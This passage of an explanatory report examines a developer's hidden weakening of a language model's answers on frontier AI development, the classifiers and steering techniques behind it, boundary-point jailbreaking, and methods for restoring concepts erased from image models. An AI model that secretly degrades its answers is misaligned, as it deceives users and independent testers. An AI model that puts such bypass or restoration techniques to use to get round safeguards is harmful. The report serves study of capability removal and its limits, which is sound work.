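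Whether masking protects a developer may depend on the country. Ahmed and colleagues cite two US judgments that found training on copyrighted books can be fair use. In both, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. A filter that prevents such copies could therefore help a developer in an American court. But a German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. That decision was under appeal in January 2026. If its reasoning stands, filtering the output will not be a complete defence in Germany.

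## Claude Fable 5 and its hidden weakening, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable language model available to the public. In a technical document published the same day, the company disclosed that Fable would give weaker answers to people who wanted help building frontier AI models, without telling them. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within two days, after an outcry from researchers. Anthropic designed this change to make the model worse at a whole kind of work, whereas MemFree only swaps individual words as a model writes.

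### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic released the model to everyone as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and to a small group of vetted partners as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists three subjects on which classifiers (separate AI systems that check for misuse) would stop Fable from answering: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, would answer instead, and the user would see a notice.

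A fourth subject appeared only in the system card, the 319-page safety document that accompanied the release. Anthropic soon rewrote the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original in full. The passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building systems that prepare data for a model's initial training, building infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable would answer these requests itself rather than pass them to another model, but "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" would make its answers less effective, without a notice to the user.

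Anthropic estimated that the hidden weakening would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The visible safeguards were much broader, triggering in just under 5 per cent of sessions. The company said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might carry similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also work on the people most willing to break them.

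Some press reports misidentified the hidden category. WinBuzzer (2026) and TechBriefly (2026) reported that Fable secretly altered its answers to suspected distillation attempts, but the original card and the launch post both list distillation among the subjects with visible safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) describes a quiet switch to Opus 4.8, but the original card ruled out any switch for requests about AI development.

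### How the three techniques work

All three techniques depend on a detector that picks out the requests to weaken. Anthropic mentioned its "detection methods" but did not describe them. It gave the three techniques as examples and did not specify which of them Fable used. The general effect of each technique is well known.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Suppose a user asks for code to train a model on a thousand chips at once. The detector flags the request, and the system adds an instruction hidden from the user, perhaps to keep to textbook methods and leave out optimisations. It could also make the request vaguer, much as OpenAI's image system replaced brand names with generic descriptions. The model then processes the altered text as usual, so the answer gets worse only to the extent that the model follows the instruction.

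A steering vector changes the model's internal states. A language model works in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, h. To make a steering vector, a developer collects two contrasting sets of examples, such as expert answers and mediocre ones, and runs the model on both. The developer then averages the internal states at one layer for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

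v = mean(h for mediocre answers) − mean(h for expert answers)

When the detector flags a request, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the model's state at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If each state had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for expert answers and (1, 2) for mediocre ones, v would be (−2, 1). With α at 0.5, a state of (4, 1) would become (3, 1.5), and every later layer would compute from the shifted state. With α at zero, the model works as before. Too high a value tends to produce incoherent text, which would reveal the patch.

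Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on to the model, and LoRA is the best-known version. The weights of one layer form a large grid, W, and LoRA adds to it the product of two narrow grids, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. To weaken a model on one subject, a developer could train this add-on on mediocre answers about that subject. The software would load the add-on only for flagged requests. Developers can also train a whole model to underperform on chosen subjects, but they would then need a second, unweakened copy for other users.

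### Why this was masking

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised after the outcry, Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities, and tested Fable 5 to see what the public would get. The ability to help with frontier AI development was therefore in Fable's weights all along, and Anthropic could restore it without data or training by switching off the patch, even if the patch was a LoRA add-on.

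It is less clear whether the limit applied to outside users of Mythos 5. The launch post mentions only that Anthropic would lift the cybersecurity safeguards for the first partners. Either way, the capability was masked, not removed, because Anthropic had the unpatched model and the same weights also served every Fable user whose requests the detector did not flag.

To get the capability back, a user had to word a request so that the detector missed it, and received no notice confirming success. Someone who stole the weights would not have had this difficulty. Anthropic acknowledged this about biology, judging that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected capabilities, for example through theft.

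How much weaker the answers were is unknown. Anthropic gave no figure in its description of the patch, and outsiders had about two days to study it and no unpatched model for comparison.

### Reasoning failures in the prototypes

When Anthropic revised the card, it kept one part of its account of the hidden safeguards. Under model welfare, Anthropic (2026) reported that early prototypes of the safeguards had caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. It compared these failures to "answer thrashing", its term for a model going back and forth without settling on an answer, and described the result as "apparent distress".

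Anthropic then tracked that distress during development, using outward signs and probes trained to detect distress in the model's internal states. The launched version showed no more apparent distress than the model without safeguards. This part of the card gives no scores for either version, so readers have to trust the comparison. Anthropic considers its models' moral status uncertain and does not present these measurements as proof that the model feels anything.

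Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 internal documents describing the safeguards, then interviewed it about them. The model raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the main ones resolved by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement to the hidden version but still expressed some concerns about the replacement. Anthropic warns in the same card that the model's accounts of itself may be a product of its training, and Mythos 5 often said this in interviews too.

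Whatever the failures meant for the model's welfare, they show that weakening one skill at run time can disrupt a model's reasoning in ways the developer did not intend. A user who ran into such a failure without being told of the weakening would have taken it for an ordinary fault.

### The backlash and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from both open-source researchers who often oppose Anthropic and AI safety experts who usually side with it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging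 others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

The Next Web reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading the firm's work on running AI models efficiently on graphics chips. That work is close to the restricted subjects, so the complaint is plausible. But SemiAnalysis could not see whether the patch had triggered, and an unpatched model also makes mistakes.

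Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a fuller statement from the company's developer account explaining the original decision. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

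Under the new arrangement, Anthropic's apps send flagged requests about AI development to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to the model get an open refusal by default, with a category for the reason, but can choose to have flagged requests switch automatically to Opus instead. The answer from Opus is still weaker, but the user knows about the switch.

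The critics had objected to both the restriction and the secrecy, and Anthropic ended only the secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the restricted category entirely would have been much better.

### The case for hiding the weakening

People who try to break safeguards usually learn from failed attempts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute. The attacker starts with a prompt, checks whether a classifier flags it, and repeatedly rewords it, keeping the changes that bring it closer to getting through. With a visible notice, the attacker knows whether each prompt was flagged. If the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer, the attacker has to judge the quality of every response, which is slower and much less certain.

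The same reasoning explains why a hidden safeguard can affect fewer people. If attackers can find exactly which requests trigger a visible safeguard, the developer has to widen it well beyond the dangerous requests, so it also catches many harmless ones. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned after the reversal that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

One difficulty with this argument is that Anthropic did not use the method where misuse would be most dangerous. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out, Fable could also have pretended to search for security flaws and then reported only basic ones. Anthropic's statement suggests an explanation but does not state it. Outside testers had already attacked the company's cybersecurity classifiers for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so those classifiers may have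 been ready for visible use when the classifier for AI development was not.

Readers of the same essay disagreed about whether secrecy would have worked. One argued that Chinese developers would recognise the pattern within a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another replied that somebody who had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research would have trouble recognising a weakened answer. A large laboratory could measure the results, for instance by comparing the speed of training code written by Fable and by Opus 4.8. Students and small research groups, who worried Anthropic least, would find that harder to afford, so the secrecy might have worked best against them.

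### The case against

The most direct objection is that hidden weakening deceives the user. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it could not restrict AI research openly too. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind, and he disliked the idea of a model corrupting its replies to protect the company's goals.

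The launch post listed the subjects that the classifiers covered but left this one out. Anthropic could argue that the weakening wasn't fully secret because it had published the policy, but a user can't tell from the policy whether it applied to a particular answer.

That uncertainty affects far more people than the patch does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives bad answers to 10 per cent of ordinary requests, and that a hidden patch spoils 90 per cent of the requests it touches. If it touches 0.03 per cent of all requests, about one bad answer in 370 is deliberate:

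(0.0003 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0003 × 0.9 + 0.9997 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0027

For an engineer whose work is close to the restricted subjects, the patch might affect 1 per cent of requests. About one bad answer in 12 would then be deliberate, and the other 11 would be ordinary errors. The engineer would have no way to tell which was which, so all 12 would look suspicious.

A reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that, after the reversal, Fable switched to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper. The reader found the work to be of high quality and would not have known about the switch without the notice. This is one person's experience, and Opus 4.8 may have been good enough for that task, but it suggests that careful users could easily have missed the hidden patch.

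The secrecy also threatened independent testing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared it would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, show why a notice is useful to a tester:

| Model | Score | What the tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | |
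| Fable 5 | 84.3% | In 20.9% of attempts, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 took over |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | |

Readers can attribute at least some of the gap between Fable and Mythos in these figures to the safeguards. If the weakening had been hidden, an outside tester would have recorded the lower score and concluded that the model was less capable. This error would have made Fable look safer than its weights were on AI research tasks, where outsiders most want to know how much models can speed up their own development. Anthropic gives some external evaluators versions of its models with fewer safeguards, but most researchers have only the public version.

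Hiding a safeguard also deprives developers of the complaints that help them correct it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that earlier Claude classifiers became more accurate partly because users could see and report their mistakes. The boundary of "frontier LLM development" is unclear, and much safety research involves training models or examining their internals. The essay reports that safety researchers could not tell whether their projects would trigger the patch and were reluctant to use Fable as a result. No one outside the company could have checked the estimate of 0.03 per cent, or noticed if the figure had later grown.

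The essay also compares the patch to a danger that safety researchers study, in which a model appears to help while secretly holding back. Here the developer would have caused the behaviour, rather than the model's own goals. Anthropic's system card assesses the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers. When the company made the safeguard visible, it deleted a footnote in that assessment about the alignment of models with the hidden version, because the footnote was no longer relevant.

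Hiding the patch is easiest to justify if the safeguard must stop attackers who can try thousands of prompts, and if its developer can be trusted to keep it narrow. Anthropic's critics could not check the second condition. The narrow aim benefited researchers whom a broader filter would have blocked, but they could not know that they had benefited.

### OpenAI's safe completions

A system can openly withhold part of an answer. OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's earlier models had learned mainly to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then answer in full or refuse. This worked badly for questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, because the decision depended on guessing what the user intended.

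With safe completions, OpenAI judges the model's answer instead of the user's request. During training, the model loses reward for answers that break OpenAI's safety policy, and loses more for serious breaches. Answers within the policy earn more reward the more helpful they are. The model can therefore answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest something safer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked how much electrical energy is needed to ignite a firework composition, a question that could come from somebody planning a display or building a bomb. GPT-5 declined to give the specific figures, explained why, and offered general safety guidance.

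With OpenAI's safe completions, the user receives less than they asked for, as with Fable's hidden patch, but knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere. An attacker also learns what is missing, so OpenAI gives up the protection that Anthropic hoped to gain by not telling users. Like Fable's patch, safe completions are not a way of removing the capability. The training rewards the model for leaving details out of its answers, but isn't designed to make it forget them.

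### What came next

The visible safeguards caught many harmless requests. The Understanding AI article reports that, on the day after the launch, asking Fable "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question produced a normal answer.

Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June for an unrelated reason, a US government export control directive. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable was back by August, when Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to bar work with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

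As in the previous release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, dated 1 September. The company reported fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. The card also assesses how switching between models affects behaviour. Its introduction gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects but does not mention AI development, so it is unclear whether Anthropic kept that restriction.

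## Erasing a logo, style or object from an image model

Anthropic's hidden patch on Claude Fable 5 did not change the model's underlying weights. Concept erasure, which is unlearning for image models, changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a given object, style or brand. The unbranding benchmark measured how much of a picture these methods preserve when they remove a logo. Other researchers have tested whether the model can still draw what was erased, and found that it largely keeps this ability after Erased Stable Diffusion, the best-known method.

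Most of this work uses early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune.

### How a diffusion model draws

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, its developers added random noise to pictures, in amounts from a light speckle to complete static, and trained a neural network to predict the noise. To draw a new picture, the model starts from static. The network predicts the noise and the software subtracts part of it. These two steps repeat about 50 times, each starting from the slightly cleaner result, until a picture remains. All this happens on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

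A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which enter the network through layers called cross-attention. These layers let each part of the picture draw on particular words. Because the network trained on captioned pictures, it predicts slightly different noise with the word "church" than with no prompt, and the difference between the two predictions points towards churches. That difference is usually too weak to produce a good match, so the software exaggerates it:

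ε̃ = ε(x, t) + α[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is the noisy picture at step t, c is the prompt, and α is the strength, which is greater than 1. The two predictions are ε(x, c, t) with the prompt and ε(x, t) without it. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

Suppose a picture consisted of only two numbers. The network predicts (2, 1) without a prompt and (3, 1) for "church", so the difference is (1, 0). With α at 7.5, a common setting, the software uses (2, 1) + 7.5 × (1, 0) = (9.5, 1), which pushes the picture much further towards a church than (3, 1) would.

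### The training target of Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned this guidance around. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs only the name of the concept and no pictures of it. They wanted a new model that would produce a picture x less often the more clearly it showed the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) ÷ P_old(c | x)^η

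The number η sets how severe the penalty is. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) equals P(x | c)P(c) ÷ P(x). Taking logarithms and then the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest, gives:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η[∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

P(c) drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture. A diffusion model never calculates these gradients directly, but its noise predictions stand in for them, since subtracting the predicted noise moves a picture towards more probable ones. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the training target:

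ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η[ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

This is the guidance formula with α replaced by −η. In the two-number example, with η = 1, the target for "church" is (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1). If the prediction without a prompt stays at (2, 1), adding the word "church" now changes it by (−1, 0). The software exaggerates this difference like any other, so typing "church" moves the picture away from churches.

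Training uses two copies of the model, one to be patched and one frozen. The copy being patched makes half-finished pictures from the concept's name, and the frozen copy predicts the noise in them twice, once with the name and once without. These two predictions give the training target, which therefore comes from what the original model already knows about the concept. Over 1,000 steps, training moves the patched copy towards that target.

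The derivation starts from the probability of a picture regardless of the input, but the training target only specifies what the model should predict when it receives the name. The target doesn't directly penalise the model for drawing a church in response to some other input.

How far the effect spreads depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and hardly affected other painters' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help shape a car's appearance even when the prompt doesn't mention one. It also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from other artists' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for objects and nudity, which should be erased even when the prompt doesn't name them.

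### What the patched model draws instead

A patched model still returns a finished picture. When the patch erases an artist's style, the picture usually keeps its subject and composition. Thirteen people compared pictures with five genuine works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that each picture was by the same artist. The average rating was 3.85 for real works by that artist, 3.21 for the original model's imitations and 1.12 for pictures from the model patched with ESD-x.

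Objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one kind of object erased, and ran the models' pictures through an image classifier. It recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of pictures on average, compared with 78.2 per cent before erasure. But recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly, but it cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8 to 49.4 per cent.

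Some substitutes were only partial. The patch removed the crosses from some pictures of churches but left the building, and it removed the ribs from some pictures of parachutes. The classifier still recognised 54.2 per cent of the church pictures. Other substitutes were unrelated to the request, and *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for tending to map erased concepts to completely unrelated ones. A user who asked for a church might therefore get a plain church or something else entirely, with no notice of the change.

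A stronger penalty (η) erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to the model's images of other things. With η at 1, ESD-u removed 83 per cent of nudity and lowered classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7 per cent. With η at 10, it removed 92 per cent and lowered accuracy by 34 per cent.

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their method removed concepts permanently, so that even a user with the weights could not undo it. This mattered because anyone could disable the safety filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion. However, they tested the modified model by measuring the images it generated from prompts, and did not retrain it to see whether the concepts would return.

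### Avoidance or destruction

A diffusion model will draw something coherent even when the prompt is a string of random letters. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) begins with this observation because it undermines the usual evidence for erasure. If a patched model draws a landscape when prompted with "dog", it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or the word "dog" may no longer trigger that ability.

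A patch that erases a concept may work in either of two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the patch interferes with how the prompt steers the image, but the model can still draw the concept if something else leads it there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards the concept, but the patch has made images of it so improbable that the model produces something similar instead.

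The researchers compared seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-x and ESD-u were two of them. The other five were:

- UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula, so that the concept's name has the effect of a blank or more general phrase.
- RECE, which repeats a similar calculation for inputs that still bring the concept back.
- Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept.
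- Task vectors, which train a copy to draw the concept more often and then shift the weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them.

Each test gave the patched model a different kind of help. Textual inversion fitted a new input to 100 pictures of the concept. In the completion test, the unpatched model did the first 5 or 10 of 50 drawing steps and the patched model finished the picture. The noise test added extra randomness at every step, made 24 pictures and kept the one that best matched the concept. The figures below show the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object. The last column covers objects the patch was supposed to leave alone.

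| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

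All seven look successful with an ordinary prompt and differ by less than five percentage points, but with a fitted input they range from 0.6 to 71.2 per cent.

Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u fit the avoidance account and that gradient ascent resembles destruction. Task vectors and STEREO gave mixed results. A model patched with a task vector resisted fitted inputs but filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when the researchers masked part of the painting. STEREO withstood the noise test best of all, but its score in the completion test rose from 3.2 per cent after five steps to 21.2 per cent after ten. RECE held up well against UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for effective prompts (7.2 per cent compared with 26.8 for UCE), but not against textual inversion.

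The images produced in place of an erased concept also hint at whether it was removed or only avoided. As the researchers increased the strength of each patch, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement. This would be expected if the concept had been removed and the prompt still led to the same place, where the model produced the nearest surviving concept. ESD's replacements varied much more and resembled images generated without a prompt. The paper treats this as supporting evidence only, since avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

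Some of the tests give the model part of the answer. An input fitted to 100 pictures of a French horn carries information about French horns, just as an optimised text prompt can carry the answers to a quiz. A picture that the original model has worked on for ten steps already has a rough layout. Masking is the weakest test. The mask covered about a fifth of each picture and the classifier judged the whole picture, so it is unsurprising that the classifier recognised the object in more than 60 per cent of pictures for every method. The study didn't test a model that had never seen the concepts, which would have shown how much the hints contribute by themselves.

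The gradient-ascent model partly fills that gap. It received the same hints and almost never drew the object, so the hints alone were not enough for that model. But only 52.2 per cent of its other objects were recognisable, so some of its failures may come from general damage to the model. Gradient ascent and STEREO, the two methods with the lowest scores for other objects, also best resisted UnlearnDiffAtk and the noise test.

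*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that this trade-off arises in the models themselves, because a concept overlaps with its neighbours and the overlap limits how thoroughly any method can erase one and preserve the others. Lu and colleagues raise a related question about what erasure should mean, asking whether a model without Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's.

Even destruction in this sense is not enough to count as removal, which depends on how hard the capability is to restore. None of these tests involved retraining the patched models. Gradient ascent in particular should be tested with retraining, because a language model patched that way recovered quickly when retrained.

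### Retraining a model to draw the concept again

Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained patched models in *Erased or Dormant?*. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore each one in two ways.

One was DreamBooth, a popular technique for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures. The researchers fine-tuned each patched model for 500 steps on what they call a small reference set of pictures showing the erased concept, though they don't say how many in their description of the method. The other way needed no reference pictures and reversed ESD's target, training the model for about 200 steps to push its noise prediction towards the concept instead of away from it. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object.

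| Patch | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 46.98 | 76.68 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 58.25 | 48.80 |

Reversing ESD raised the classifier's recognition rate for the objects to slightly above its original level. The rate for French horns went from 0 to 100 per cent. For the cassette player, the only concept timed, DreamBooth took only about four minutes on a single graphics card and reversed ESD about six. Before any patch, the classifier recognised only 6.75 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's cassette players.

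Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. The evidence is strong for ESD on objects, with two reservations. Liu and Zhang say the reversed training uses signals inside the erased model, but their formula leaves it unclear whether an unpatched copy helped set the target. If it did, part of the recovery came from a model that still had the concept. They also had no control model that had never been trained on the concept, so it is unknown what share of the steps normally needed to learn it those 200 steps represent.

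The DreamBooth results need more caution, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a model to draw new things. Even a model never trained on pictures of a tench might learn to draw one from the reference pictures. The results for painters suggest that some new learning did take place. Liu and Zhang measured style with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. The ESD models averaged 0.219 before erasure, 0.093 after it, and 0.666 after DreamBooth. Recovery alone can't explain a score three times the original. Reversed ESD brought the average back to 0.217, which looks much more like recovery.

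As tools for personalising image models improve, it gets easier to put back anything a developer has taken out, which Liu and Zhang call a potential paradox.

### Bringing a concept back by accident

A concept can also return when nobody is trying to restore it, which Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) called concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on other things of the same general kind. For instance, they trained on pictures of different celebrities after erasing 100 celebrities, and on other objects after erasing cars, ships and birds. The figures are the percentage of test pictures that showed an erased concept before and after this fine-tuning.

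| Method | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

The seventh method, SalUn, had erased the objects poorly to begin with. Resurgence was weaker for Iron Man, a copyrighted character. The share of pictures showing him rose from zero to 10 per cent with ESD and to 36.7 per cent with EraseDiff.

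If Jennifer Aniston's face returns after a model is trained on pictures of other celebrities, it must still have been in the weights, because those pictures cannot teach the model what she looks like. Her return is therefore better evidence of masking than DreamBooth provides. Deeb and Roger's test for language models relies on the same reasoning. After MACE erased ten celebrities from a model, 20 training steps on 250 pictures were enough for some of them to reappear.

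The erased concept sometimes appeared when the prompt did not ask for it. For example, a model with cars erased drew one when asked for an aeroplane. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all did this on at least one task. A company that fine-tuned such a model for its own products could therefore produce forbidden images by accident, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the company or the original developer should be responsible.

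To explain resurgence, they analysed a much simpler diffusion model, in which a single grid of weights predicts the noise. Erasing a concept sets the weights to zero along certain directions. Fine-tuning then pushes the weights along directions of its own. If the two sets of directions overlap, the push back into the erased directions has a minimum size:

size of the push ≥ 2√(1 − a) × √γ

In this formula, a is the share of the original picture left at a given noise level, and γ measures the overlap. If an erased concept lies along (1, 0) and fine-tuning pushes along (0.1, 0.995), a tenth of every push goes towards restoring the concept. Related concepts share features, so some overlap is likely. A second result shows that even a small push can cause a large change in directions where the fine-tuning pictures vary little. Both results apply to the simple model, and it is an open question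 whether they hold for real image generators.

### Why UCE held up

UCE resisted accidental revival better than any other method, but in Lu and colleagues' tests, inputs fitted to bring back erased objects succeeded more often against UCE than against any other method. Both results make sense if UCE has changed only what the model draws when given a name. Suriyakumar and colleagues think the edit is robust because it maps the name directly to something more general, such as "a person". Fine-tuning on other people's names is unlikely to reverse that mapping. The ability to draw the face stays in the weights, and any input that avoids the redirected name can still reach it.

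Slow recovery under one kind of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of removal. Liu and Zhang used DreamBooth to bring objects erased by UCE back to 58 per cent, even though UCE looks like the most thorough of the methods in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiment.

### Attempts to prevent revival

Researchers have since tried to make erasure survive later training. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) starts with a model from which another method has already erased a concept. It uses related concepts to work out which weight changes would bring the erased one back, and blocks those changes during fine-tuning. This could help a company keep the concept erased when it updates its own model, but somebody who wanted the concept back could presumably fine-tune without the constraint.

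Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, try to build the protection into the patched weights. They found that fine-tuning changes some attention heads, small units within the network's attention layers, much less than others. After fine-tuning, these stable heads were also closest to their state in the original model. Their method, SHACE, leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and erases the concept elsewhere, on the theory that later training will not undo the erasure.

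They tested this by erasing guns and then using DreamBooth to teach each model a particular dog from four photographs unrelated to guns. The scores below are for UnlearnDiffAtk and range from 0 to 1, where a lower score means stronger erasure.

| Method | Before the dog training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| UCE | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| ResAlign, an earlier defence | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| SHACE without protected heads | 0.04 | 0.44 |
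| SHACE | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Four pictures of a dog more than doubled ESD's score. ESD's score on a simpler measure, how often guns still appeared, also rose, from 0.02 to 0.24, but its score on a third test fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

SHACE did much better, but perhaps not for the reason its designers give. The UnlearnDiffAtk score rose by 0.06 when Li and colleagues protected the stable heads, 0.08 when they protected 30 random heads instead, 0.10 with the 30 least stable heads, and 0.40 with no heads protected. Most of the persistence therefore seems to come from protecting some heads, whichever they are. Choosing the stable ones mainly made the initial erasure more effective.

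SHACE also remained effective after two kinds of fine-tuning that were not used to design it. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor comparable methods can guarantee protection against someone who trains the model on the erased concept itself. SHACE makes accidental restoration less likely, but no one has measured how much harder it makes deliberate restoration.

### Finding out what a developer erased

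Restoring an erased concept requires knowing which one was erased, and the developer may prefer not to disclose it. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents TRACER, a method that compares the patched model's weights with those of the public original and identifies the erased concepts within seconds, without generating any images.

TRACER first subtracts the original weights from the patched ones, which leaves a grid of differences, ΔW. It then takes a long list of words and checks how strongly the differences affect the model's response to each. In simplified form, if x is the list of numbers that represents a word, scaled to length 1, the word's score is:

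score = ‖ΔWx‖² ÷ ‖ΔW‖²

Suppose inputs have two numbers and the patch has changed the response only along the first. "Church", at (1, 0), scores 1, and "banana", at (0, 1), scores 0. "Castle", at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.64 even though nobody erased castles, because the model represents castles and churches in similar ways. To correct for this, TRACER picks the highest-scoring word, sets aside the part of the change that it explains, and scores the rest again. In this example, "church" explains the whole change, which leaves nothing for "castle" to explain. TRACER estimates how many concepts the developer erased by finding when the best remaining word no longer stands out from the others.

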